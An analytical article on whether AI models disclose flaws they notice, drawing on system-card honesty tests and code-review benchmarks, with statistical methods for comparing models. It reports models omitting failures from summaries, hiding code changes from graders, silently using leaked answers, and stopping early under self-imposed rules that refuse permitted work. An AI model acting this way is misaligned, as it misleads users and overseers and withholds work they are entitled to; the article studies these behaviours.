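In the code-summary test, the signs of failure are already in the conversation, and a model that can write complex software can presumably understand that a test failed. Mythos Preview's 27.6% is especially hard to attribute to a lack of ability, because Opus 4.8 did far better despite being less capable overall. But a model can give no weight to a line of test output, so the result doesn't prove that Mythos Preview noticed each failure and withheld it.

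The flawed-analysis test offers stronger evidence, since Anthropic reports that the models' main failure was to notice the questionable logic and give the number anyway. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the failures followed this pattern, which matters because different failures need different fixes. For example, two hypothetical models, D and E, might each report a false number in 20 of 100 analyses. D's reasoning mentions the broken data in 18 of those 20 cases, and E's in only 2. D mostly needs to become more forthcoming, while E probably needs to examine the data more carefully. Both counts are minimums, because a model may notice more than it writes down.

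Anthropic describes in detail one case in which a model noticed a problem but did not report it. An early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and saw that one receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. It planned in its visible reasoning to include both charges and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. The written plan leaves little doubt that the model had noticed the problem.

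Anthropic also examined this session with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. At the same point in the reasoning, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. This may explain why the model dropped the note, but the translation may be inaccurate. The case can't show how common such omissions are, because Anthropic drew it from sessions that its monitoring had flagged as concerning.

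The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often Claude models' reasoning diverged from their outputs when they took over a session in which an AI research agent had already begun to undermine safety research. The rates, which Anthropic reproduces in the Opus 5 card, were 1.6% for Opus 5, 2.7% for Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. This task is very different from code review, and a divergence need not involve a hidden flaw. Still, Opus 4.8's rate was twice that of Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.8 was much better at disclosing failures in summaries. That improvement apparently didn't come from its reasoning and outputs matching more closely in general.

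A model's silence about a flaw it has noticed may be reasonable. In one of the Opus 5 evaluations, the model considered noting some limitations and possible fixes, judged them to be outside the scope of the task, and decided to "mention nothing about it". Whether such a decision is a failure depends on what the user would have wanted to know. A user would clearly want to know about a wrong average, but perhaps not about a minor design decision. In the code-summary test, the tester decides which events are important. Anthropic writes only that silence about a noticed problem "could be considered" an alignment failure.

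A model that didn't notice a flaw may have failed to look for it, even though it could have found it. Anthropic calls this lazy investigation.

### Two tests named "lazy investigation"

The "lazy investigation" test in the Opus 5 card is a different test from the one in the Opus 4.8 card.

| | Opus 4.8 card | Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Small, misleading codebase | Simulated computer system with a failing job |
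| Task | Work out which value the code will use | Find the cause and take the right action |
| Failure | Giving the wrong value | Taking a healthy machine out of use |
| First Claude model with a perfect score | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |

In the version of the test for Opus 4.8, Anthropic might define a function that silently caps the value it receives. For example, an online shop's code might limit discounts to 20% in one file, and the user might ask what happens when another function requests a 50% discount. A careless reader would answer 50%, but the model has to follow the value through several files to get the right answer. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, and Opus 4.7, the next best, was wrong 25% of the time.

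Opus 4.7 may have made those errors because it couldn't follow the code, or because it guessed from function names when it could have checked. The errors alone therefore don't show that it was lazy. A tester could find out by telling the model to trace every call. If the errors disappeared, the model had been able to follow the code but hadn't done so. The test also isn't strictly a disclosure test, because the user asks directly about the value that the hidden cap changes.

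In the version for Opus 5, the model investigates why a computing job keeps failing and can act on its conclusion, for example by cordoning a node (marking a machine so that it receives no new jobs). The evidence is confusing, and a hasty investigation would blame a machine that a proper check would show to be healthy. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem, and Anthropic calls it the first Claude model to saturate the test. Someone who compared only the test names and scores would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.8 had a perfect score in its own card and had lost it by July.

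Another problem with the node version is that the right decision is always to leave the machine alone, so a model can score well by being reluctant to act. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 scores higher than Mythos 5 because it is generally more hesitant, not more thorough.

Adding faulty machines to the test would separate hesitation from thoroughness. With 100 healthy and 100 faulty machines, a hesitant model might cordon 5 of the healthy ones and 20 of the faulty ones, while a thorough model might cordon 10 and 90. On the healthy machines alone, the hesitant model scores higher, at 95% to 90%. But the thorough model is far better at telling healthy machines from faulty ones, with a d′ of 2.6 against 0.8.

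Opus 5's perfect score could in principle also come from hesitation. Some evidence against this comes from the coding benchmark FrontierCode, where Anthropic found that at higher effort levels Opus 5 tended to make more changes than the task required. But a model that readily rewrites code may still hesitate to shut down machines, so this doesn't rule out hesitation.

The overconfidence test also changed between the two cards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used one version, scored from 0 to 5, in which the user quoted a teammate's faulty command and the model was supposed to check it. In another, the model had no tools and had to admit that it didn't know the right command. The Opus 5 card reports a single version scored from 1 to 5, so the scores in the two cards can't be compared directly.

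### Disclosure in automated audits

Each of these tests covers only one kind of omission. Anthropic also runs a broad audit in which an investigator model sets up a situation, the Claude model under test responds, and a judge model scores the conversation on several dozen traits. The investigator can play the user, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios.

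Three of the scores in the audit of Opus 5 bear directly on disclosure:

- "Important omissions" covers cases in which the model leaves out something that obviously matters to the user.
- "Failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior" is the same kind of silence about what the model itself did earlier in the session.
- "False completion claims" are statements that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't.

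Anthropic reports large gains for Opus 5 on both kinds of omission. It also found that, as a side effect of fuller disclosure, Opus 5 sometimes described its own bad behaviour in an over-dramatic or distracting way. Anthropic considers this harmless, but developers who have to read these descriptions may disagree. Tests that contain only flawed material can't detect this kind of over-reporting.

A low average audit score doesn't show that a model is usually candid when it has something to disclose, because the judge scores almost every conversation on every trait, including traits that could hardly come up. Suppose 5% of conversations give the model something to disclose, and it conceals the matter in half of them. If the judge gives each concealment a 7 and every other conversation a 1, the lowest possible score, the model averages 1.15. A model that disclosed everything would average 1.00.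 Anthropic notes that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

The judge also has to recognise the omission. Mythos 5 was the judge in the audit of Mythos 5.1, so a flaw that both models overlook may not count against the newer one. A Claude judge might also be lenient towards another Claude model. In one experiment, Anthropic labelled transcripts as coming from either Claude or another developer's AI. The label made no measurable difference to Opus 4.8's scores, while Opus 4.7 showed a small bias of at most 0.4 on a ten-point scale. All the transcripts actually came from a smaller Claude model, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label, not whether a judge recognises and favours its own writing.

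Anthropic has a separate measure that uses the model's real work, though only from training. An automated classifier flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts its actions. In a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. Most models between those two had rates of 0.16% to 0.30%.

These rates are shares of all episodes, including those in which nothing went wrong, so they are not directly comparable with the 3.7% from the code-summary test. If the model had something to cover up in one episode in 20, 0.18% of all episodes would be 3.6% of the relevant ones. The classifier also flags only clear contradictions, so it might pass a report that describes the finished work accurately but leaves out a failing test.

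### Hidden changes and unfinished work

Anthropic's honesty results for Opus 5 don't include the code-summary test, so they contain no figure to compare directly with the 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, include a similar test. On its Transparency Hub, which briefly summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude hid some of its code changes from the automated grader in certain training exercises in order to pass. Anthropic gave models the records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes.

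Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes in 96.2% of its summaries. Opus 5.5 did about equally well, and the other Claude models in the test did worse. Sonnet 5.5's omission rate of 3.8% is almost the same as Opus 4.8's in the code-summary test, but this doesn't show that the models are equally candid, because the sessions and the failures differ. Omissions are also harder to excuse in the hidden-changes test. A model might reasonably leave out a small design decision, but few users would think an attempt to deceive the grader isn't worth mentioning.

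The Hub also covers programming tasks in which the model can access the answer, for example in a newer version of the software that already contains the fix. Anthropic measured how often the model used the answer without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5. A model can improve on this measure by disclosing more or by using such answers less. A model that uses the answer in 20% of tasks and discloses this half the time has a rate of 10%, the same as a model that uses it in 10% of tasks and never discloses it.

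Volunteering bad news is a different trait from not lying. The public test MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt puts pressure on it. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 did worse on MASK than Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview left failures out of far more summaries. Opus 4.8 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was especially prone to reporting flawed results. Similarly, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 on MASK but better on most of its other honesty tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, concluded that the model's honesty had improved "quite a bit across the board". This is a fair summary of the comparison with Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Opus 4.8 on MASK too, but not of the comparison with Mythos Preview.

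Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Testers found that they communicate more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But a clear summary can still omit a failure, and these models may have more unfinished work to report. The Russian news article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) cites the system card on how often Mythos 5.2 stopped too early. In repeated coding tests, 6% to 13% of its sessions ended with work undone that it could have completed, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. In one set of open-ended research tasks, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions.

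An Anthropic representative said that excessive caution caused the unfinished tasks users complained about. During long sessions, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic could reduce the early stops by changing the harness (the instructions and software around the model), so the harness is part of the problem. The reported percentages measure only whether the model finished, so a session in which it stops early and explains what is missing counts the same as one in which it stops early and presents the work as complete.

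Planted flaws may also become less informative with these models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. A model that suspects a test may mention flaws it would otherwise leave out.

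## How flagging defects relates to coding benchmark scores

Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on coding benchmarks, which test whether it can write or repair code. SWE-bench, for example, runs automated tests on the model's fix for a reported bug. A team choosing a model to review code may have little other evidence, so it matters whether a model that writes better code also flags more defects.

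### Why the two could part

A model that writes code can often run the tests and try again until they pass. A reviewer usually receives code that already passes its tests, and has to work out what input or circumstance would break it. The reviewer must also decide to report what it finds. Coding benchmarks don't measure this step, because a fix passes or fails regardless of what the model writes about it.

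Writing code and reviewing it both require a model to understand what the code does, and a model that debugs its own program is looking for faults in it. One view is therefore that models get better at flagging defects as their general capability improves. If so, coding scores and review scores should rank models in about the same order, even among the best models, and small models should do worse at review whatever the prompt.

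The opposing view is that flagging is largely a disposition, which developers can strengthen or weaken without changing how well the model codes. If so, models with equal coding scores could flag very different numbers of defects, and a new prompt or extra training could change what a model flags while its coding score stays the same. Both views could be partly right, with capability limiting which defects a model finds and disposition determining how many of those it reports to the user.

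### Judging programs that are nearly correct

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured writing code and finding faults on the same problems. It used competition programming problems that older models had mostly failed to solve, along with wrong solutions written by language models. The final set has 173 wrong solutions to 76 problems, and each solution passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests.

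The model receives a problem and a program, and judges whether the program is correct. If it judges the program incorrect, it must write an input and the correct output as a test that exposes the fault. For the code that averages a kettle's ratings and counts a missing rating as zero, the test could be the ratings 5, 4, 5, 4 and one missing, with 4.5 as the correct output. A scoring program checks that the input follows the problem's rules, that a correct human-written solution gives the stated output, and that the faulty program doesn't.

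All the programs seem to be faulty, so a model that condemned everything would get a perfect score for judgement. The exposing test guards against this, since general suspicion isn't enough to write one. The results are in percent:

| Model | Solves the problem itself | Judges the program faulty | Judges it faulty and exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
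| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9 | 75.1 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 71.1 | 85.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 78.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 46.0 | 57.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 39.9 | 15.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70 of the 76 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 44, yet Sonnet exposed far more faults. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the reasoning needed to expose faults "does not scale with general coding ability". *VIBEPASS*, a summary from Salesforce, where most of the team work, contrasts the result with scores above 90% on standard coding benchmarks. That comparison is a little unfair because these problems are much harder. On average, the models solved them only 63% of the time,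 and judged and exposed the faults 50% of the time.

Repairing a program is a different task again. When the models knew that a program was faulty but had no test, Gemini 3 Flash repaired the most, at 70.5%, while Opus 4.6 repaired 59.0%. These figures don't seem to cover exactly the same programs as the table. A model that can solve the problem from scratch can replace a faulty program without working out what was wrong with it, so it can score well on repair and still be poor at finding faults.

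Bansal and colleagues also told the models that every program had a bug and asked only for a test that would expose it. On average, the models then exposed the bug in 34% of the programs they had earlier judged correct. Opus 4.6 did so for 13 of 30. The models may have detected signs of a bug earlier without reporting them, or they may have searched harder once they were told there was one. Some of these successes could also have been luck, because the average faulty program fails 39% of its official tests, so even a poorly chosen input may expose the bug.

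### Calculating the correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The tester ranks the models on both measures, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In *VIBEPASS*, the squared differences between the ranks for solving and for judging add up to 78.5, so ρ = 1 − 471 ÷ 1,716 = 0.73. The table below gives this and three other correlations with solving, calculated from the published scores. The intervals are approximate.

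| Correlation of solving with | Models | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | All 12 | 0.73 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Judging and exposing | All 12 | 0.46 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Judging | 8 best at solving | 0.16 | −0.7 to 0.8 |
| Judging and exposing | 8 best at solving | −0.73 | −0.95 to 0 |

Across all 12 models, those with higher coding scores were clearly better at finding faults, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fault-finding doesn't scale with coding ability. But the correlation depends on four weak models at the bottom of both rankings, and it nearly disappears without them. A team choosing between leading models would learn very little about their fault-finding from their coding scores.

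The correlation of −0.73 doesn't show that skill at writing code harms fault-finding. The three models best at writing code are all Gemini models, and all three did relatively poorly at exposing faults. Without them, the correlation among the other five is 0.05. Models from one developer share training methods and data, so they are not independent observations, and the intervals understate the uncertainty. Bansal and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and some ranks depend on tiny differences. Opus 4.6, for example, solved two more problems than GPT-5.2.

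A correlation across only five or six models is almost uninformative. With six models, a ρ of 0.8 has a confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.98. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings give a ρ of at least 0.9. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 8% of the time.

Saturated tests cause another problem. If every model has a perfect score, as three Claude models did on Anthropic's flawed-analysis test, there is no ranking to correlate with coding benchmark scores. If the scores differ by only a point or two, the ranking may be mostly noise.

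Pereira and colleagues checked their own benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2*, by testing whether models with higher SWE-bench scores detected more of its known bugs, as they expected. Both GPT-5 models beat the two smaller open-weight models. This is weak evidence for the relation, because they tested only four models and GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5.2 when both reviewed in a loop. The check is also somewhat circular, because a failure would have looked like a fault in the benchmark rather than evidence against the relation.

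### Reasoning models and small models

*Pull Requests with Bugs* has 60 code review questions that require several steps of reasoning about code with missing context. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did up to 25% better than models that don't. However, the reasoning models were Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and the others were Llama models, so differences in developer or training data could also explain the gap. The 25% figure is also the largest of several comparisons, and on 60 questions even a gap of 25 percentage points would be 15 answers. A fairer test would compare one model with its reasoning on and off.

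*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) makes the case for small models. It tested five models with the same review prompt on 150 code changes, 100 with bugs injected by a program and 50 from real bug fixes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher recall than the larger and more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29.3% against 24.8%) and a slightly higher F1, but lower precision (48.6% against 55.8%).

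Haiku's advantage was greater on Martian's offline test, where it found 56 of 136 known issues and Sonnet found 30, but Haiku also made twice as many comments. Its 87 additional comments contained 26 additional hits, a precision of 30%, which isn't much worse than Sonnet's 35%, so they were worth having on this test. This doesn't show that Haiku is better at finding bugs, because Sonnet might have found just as many if the prompt had asked it for more comments. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that Sonnet sets "an overly conservative threshold".

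The study warrants caution, partly because Raj works for VibeOps, which sells a review tool and supplied the prompt. Haiku's F1 was also only 6.6% on the 50 real changes, compared with 84.7% on the injected bugs. Kumar and colleagues blame the size and messiness of real changes, but Haiku's F1 was 36.4% on Martian's pull requests, which are also real. A more likely cause is the list of defects, which the researchers extracted automatically from the lines that each fix removed or changed. They don't report reversing the fixes before review, so the models may have been reviewing changes that had already removed the bugs they were meant to find.

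The results for pairs of models contain a clear error. Kumar and colleagues combined Haiku's findings with those of one other model, keeping everything that either had flagged. They report that recall fell:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 48.6% | 29.3% | 36.5% |
| Haiku or Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7% | 22.6% | 33.3% |
| Haiku or GPT-5.4 mini | 63.4% | 22.3% | 33.1% |
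| Haiku or Minimax M2.7 | 66.4% | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| Haiku or GLM-5 Turbo | 69.4% | 19.5% | 30.4% |

This is impossible if the scoring was the same throughout. The combined list contains every defect that Haiku flagged, so its recall must be at least 29.3%. The stated explanation, that the second model adds false positives, doesn't fit either, because precision went up.

The combined lists may have been scored more strictly than Haiku's own. In the paper's breakdown by programming language, which covers the same 150 changes, Haiku has 61 correct findings and 29 wrong ones, a precision of about 68% and a recall of about 17%. Every pair has higher recall and a higher F1 than Haiku alone by those figures, which would reverse the paper's conclusion that combining models doesn't help.

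### Ten models in one harness

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on size and capability. Its benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and developers found the other half later. Ten models reviewed the code in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, where they could search the whole project and run code. The table gives results for seven of them, averaged over the two halves.

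| Model | Findings per review | Bug is the top finding | Bug is in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 36.6% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 36.4% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 29.9% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 25.3% | 33.0% |

Haiku came last of the ten, although it posted more findings than Opus 4.6. This fits the capability view and suggests that Haiku's success in the study by Kumar and colleagues won't carry over to harder reviews. Yang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4.6, so their study doesn't directly repeat its comparison with Haiku. Pooling also helped in their study: when GPT-5.6 Sol merged three of its own independent reviews into one, recall in the top five rose by 2.4 points on the bugs reviewers had caught and 4.6 points on those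 they had missed.

The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, which Yang and colleagues present as five months of growing review capability, probably reflects some real improvement, but part of it comes from Opus 5 listing more findings. The share of bugs in the top five findings rose by 24 points, while the share in first place rose by only 6. Opus 5 lists nearly three times as many findings, and a model that lists only two can't fill five places. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive reviews, Opus 4.8 rose to about 64% and Opus 5 slipped to about 71%, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.6 points to about 7. Roughly half of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore came from how much each model reported under the default prompt. The benchmark measures only recall, so it can't show how many false alarms the longer lists contained.

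A single coding score cannot always predict which of two models will catch more bugs, because the order can reverse with the choice of harness and benchmark. In Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 caught about 11 percentage points more of the bugs than Opus 4.6 did. *OpenCodeReview* ran both models in Claude Code on AACR-Bench and found that Opus 4.8's recall was about 16 points lower than Opus 4.6's.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8

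Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, up from 64.3% for Opus 4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 87.6% to 88.6%. In the code-summary test, which is probably the basis for Anthropic's claim of a fourfold improvement, the share of summaries that left out important failures fell from somewhere between 15% and 25% to 3.7%.

The share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that the model failed fell by about a seventh, while the share of misleading summaries fell by at least three quarters. That looks like a change in disposition, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because the scales differ and a small gain in ability could have a large effect on an easy test. Mythos Preview provides stronger evidence, because it is more capable overall than Opus 4.8 but left failures out of far more summaries.

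Anthropic believes that these disclosure tests differ significantly from anything in the training data, which is some reason to think that Opus 4.8 didn't merely learn to pass them. But the tests are weak evidence of whether a model can find a hidden bug in someone else's pull request. On the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 caught 58.3% of the bugs and GPT-5.5 caught 55.6%, although their SWE-bench Pro scores in Anthropic's card are more than ten points apart. Of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, GPT-5.5 caught slightly more than Opus 4.8.

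### Faults in the coding benchmarks

Coding scores are imperfect measures of coding ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop using that benchmark, partly because models had increasingly seen its problems in training. It had also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

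At least 82 of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, which means it failed about 57 tasks, so it must have passed at least 25 of the faulty ones. A model can pass a faulty task by luck or because it has memorised the original fix. At this level, a higher score may reflect more memorisation as much as better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable and describes tests that require a class name the task never mentions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because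 some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If Anthropic used that set, Opus 4.8's 4.9-point gain equals about 36 tasks, while OpenAI's estimate implies that about 220 tasks are broken. The gain may well be real, since Opus 4.8 also improved on several other coding tests, but its size is uncertain.

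These faults affect any correlation with review scores. Random errors pull it towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences. If the true correlation between coding and flagging is 0.8 and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the tester should expect a measured correlation of about 0.52. A weak measured correlation is therefore poor evidence that coding and flagging are separate abilities.

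Memorisation could raise a model's coding and review scores together even if the model had become no better at either task. *CR-Bench* takes its bugs from SWE-bench, so a model that remembers them has an advantage on both benchmarks. A tester can reduce this risk by using recent code for the review test and different projects for the coding test.

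## Experiments that tell a changed model from a test artefact

A new model may flag more or fewer defects than its predecessor by chance, because of some feature of the test, because its reporting threshold has moved, or because its ability to find defects has changed. A tester can check these explanations in roughly that order, since the early checks take little effort and the later ones are hard to interpret without them.

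### Running both models side by side

The first step is to run the old model again, on the same version of the test and at the same time as the new one, rather than rely on published scores. Flores (2026), in *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review*, reports that CodeRabbit's review system caught 68 of 100 known issues with Claude Opus 4.7. In the company's later test of Opus 5, it caught 55.2%. This lower score doesn't establish that Opus 5 is a weaker reviewer, because the company's usual models caught 55% in the first test and 61.1% in the second, so the baseline, the test or both had changed. Comparing the two Claude models would require a new run of Opus 4.7 on the later test.

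An unchanged test can give a different result when it is repeated. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described impossible designs, such as a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it would burst. A model should reject these designs rather than report them as solved. Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks. Nine days later, with the same prompt, it rejected 13 of the same 18. The difference could be chance, or the provider may have changed how it runs the model.

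On the second occasion, Yang and Wang also tried a reworded prompt, and Opus 5 rejected 17 disks. That was four more than in the other run that day, but the new wording would seem to have added eight if compared with the earlier run.

### Ruling out chance

Opus 4.7's 13-point lead over CodeRabbit's baseline looks large, but 100 issues is a small sample. If the two scores came from separate sets of issues, the standard error of the difference would be

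√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.4 to +26 points, so the two reviewers could just about be equally good.

However, both setups reviewed the same issues, which allows a more precise comparison. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses only the issues that one reviewer caught and the other missed. An issue is a gain if only the new reviewer caught it and a loss if only the old one did. If the reviewers were equally good, gains and losses would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

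Flores doesn't report the gains and losses. Each row below is consistent with the published totals of 55 and 68.

| Gains | Losses | Both caught | Neither caught | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 50 | 27 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 12 | 43 | 20 | 0.047 |
| 33 | 20 | 35 | 12 | 0.10 |

The simplest large-sample formula gives 0.07 for the last row. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects the approximation in such cases and also gives 0.10.

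The result is significant only if there were no more than 12 losses. If the two reviewers' successes were unrelated, we would expect about 18 losses. Reviewers usually agree to some extent on which bugs are easy, so the real number is probably lower and the gain is probably more than chance. CodeRabbit could settle this by publishing the split.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 issues are independent. If several come from the same pull request, a reviewer that misinterprets the change may miss all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct the standard error for such clusters. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

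### How many runs and how many defects

Some gains and losses would appear even if the tester compared two runs of the old model. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times with identical settings. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test items passed in some runs and failed in others. A tester can therefore run the old model twice and count the gains and losses between runs to see how many to expect when nothing has changed.

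In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test.

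Smaller differences take more runs to detect. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a tester needs about nine runs per model to detect a difference of two points, and 36 to detect one point. Comparisons based on a few runs can easily be wrong. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. With only three runs of each, the weaker combination would have come out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons.

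Differences between single runs are also suspect in published results. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on changing web applications, the main scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.001, while each model's score varies by about 0.025 between runs. A larger average lead can depend on very few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lead of 0.054 on a family of tasks, including a lead of 0.300 on one task, with no repeated runs to check it.

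More runs cannot make up for a shortage of defects. For two models with similar run-to-run variation, Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect becomes

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √[(ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ n]

where n is the number of defects and K is the number of runs per model. The variance between runs on the same defect is σ², and ω² is the variance of the true gap between the models from one defect to the next. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level.

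Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but he uses ω² = 1/9, when the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the two models' scores gives 1/12. The correct value gives about 727 questions. If σ² is 1/6, as in another of his examples, a test with 100 defects can reliably detect a difference of 18 points with one run per model and 11 points with five. More runs could not lower this below 8 points. A true difference of 13 points, the size of CodeRabbit's gain, would reach significance only about half the time with one run per model.

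### Comparing forty metrics

Developers often compare two models on dozens of metrics. Anthropic's automated audit, for instance, scores several dozen traits. If a tester compares two identical models on 40 metrics and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a difference, they will find two false differences on average. If the metrics are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

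Holm's correction lowers this chance to at most 5%. The tester multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next smallest by 39 and so on, and stops at the first result of 0.05 or more. Even a few comparisons can matter. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), two language models differed on 23 cases, with 17 in favour of one and 6 in favour of the other, for a p-value of 0.035. The study compared only four pairs of models, but the correction raised this value to 0.104, above the 0.05 threshold.

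Yang and Wang applied the correction to 40 paired tests. In some of these, they told the models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine, and declining scored zero. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, with a corrected p-value of 0.0095. Opus 5 went from 9 to 18, but its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.14 after the correction.

Nine gains and no losses are still decent evidence that the prompt affected Opus 5. The correction reduces the chance of making even one false claim among the 40, but it also misses some real effects. It is better to choose one main metric, such as recall on serious defects, before the test and to treat surprises on the others as ideas to test on new data.

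### Crossing two models with two prompts

If the difference is unlikely to be chance, the tester can find out whether it depends on the instructions. An efficient way to do this is to have each model review the same defects under two different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks only for serious problems and the other asks for everything, with these results for recall:

| | "Only serious problems" | "Report everything" | Effect of the broader prompt |
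|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 70% | +8 points |
| New model | 48% | 78% | +30 points |
| New minus old | −14 points | +8 points | 22 points |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the amount by which the prompt's effect differs between the models: (78 − 48) − (70 − 62) = 22. Subtracting one gap between the models from the other gives the same result: 8 − (−14) = 22.

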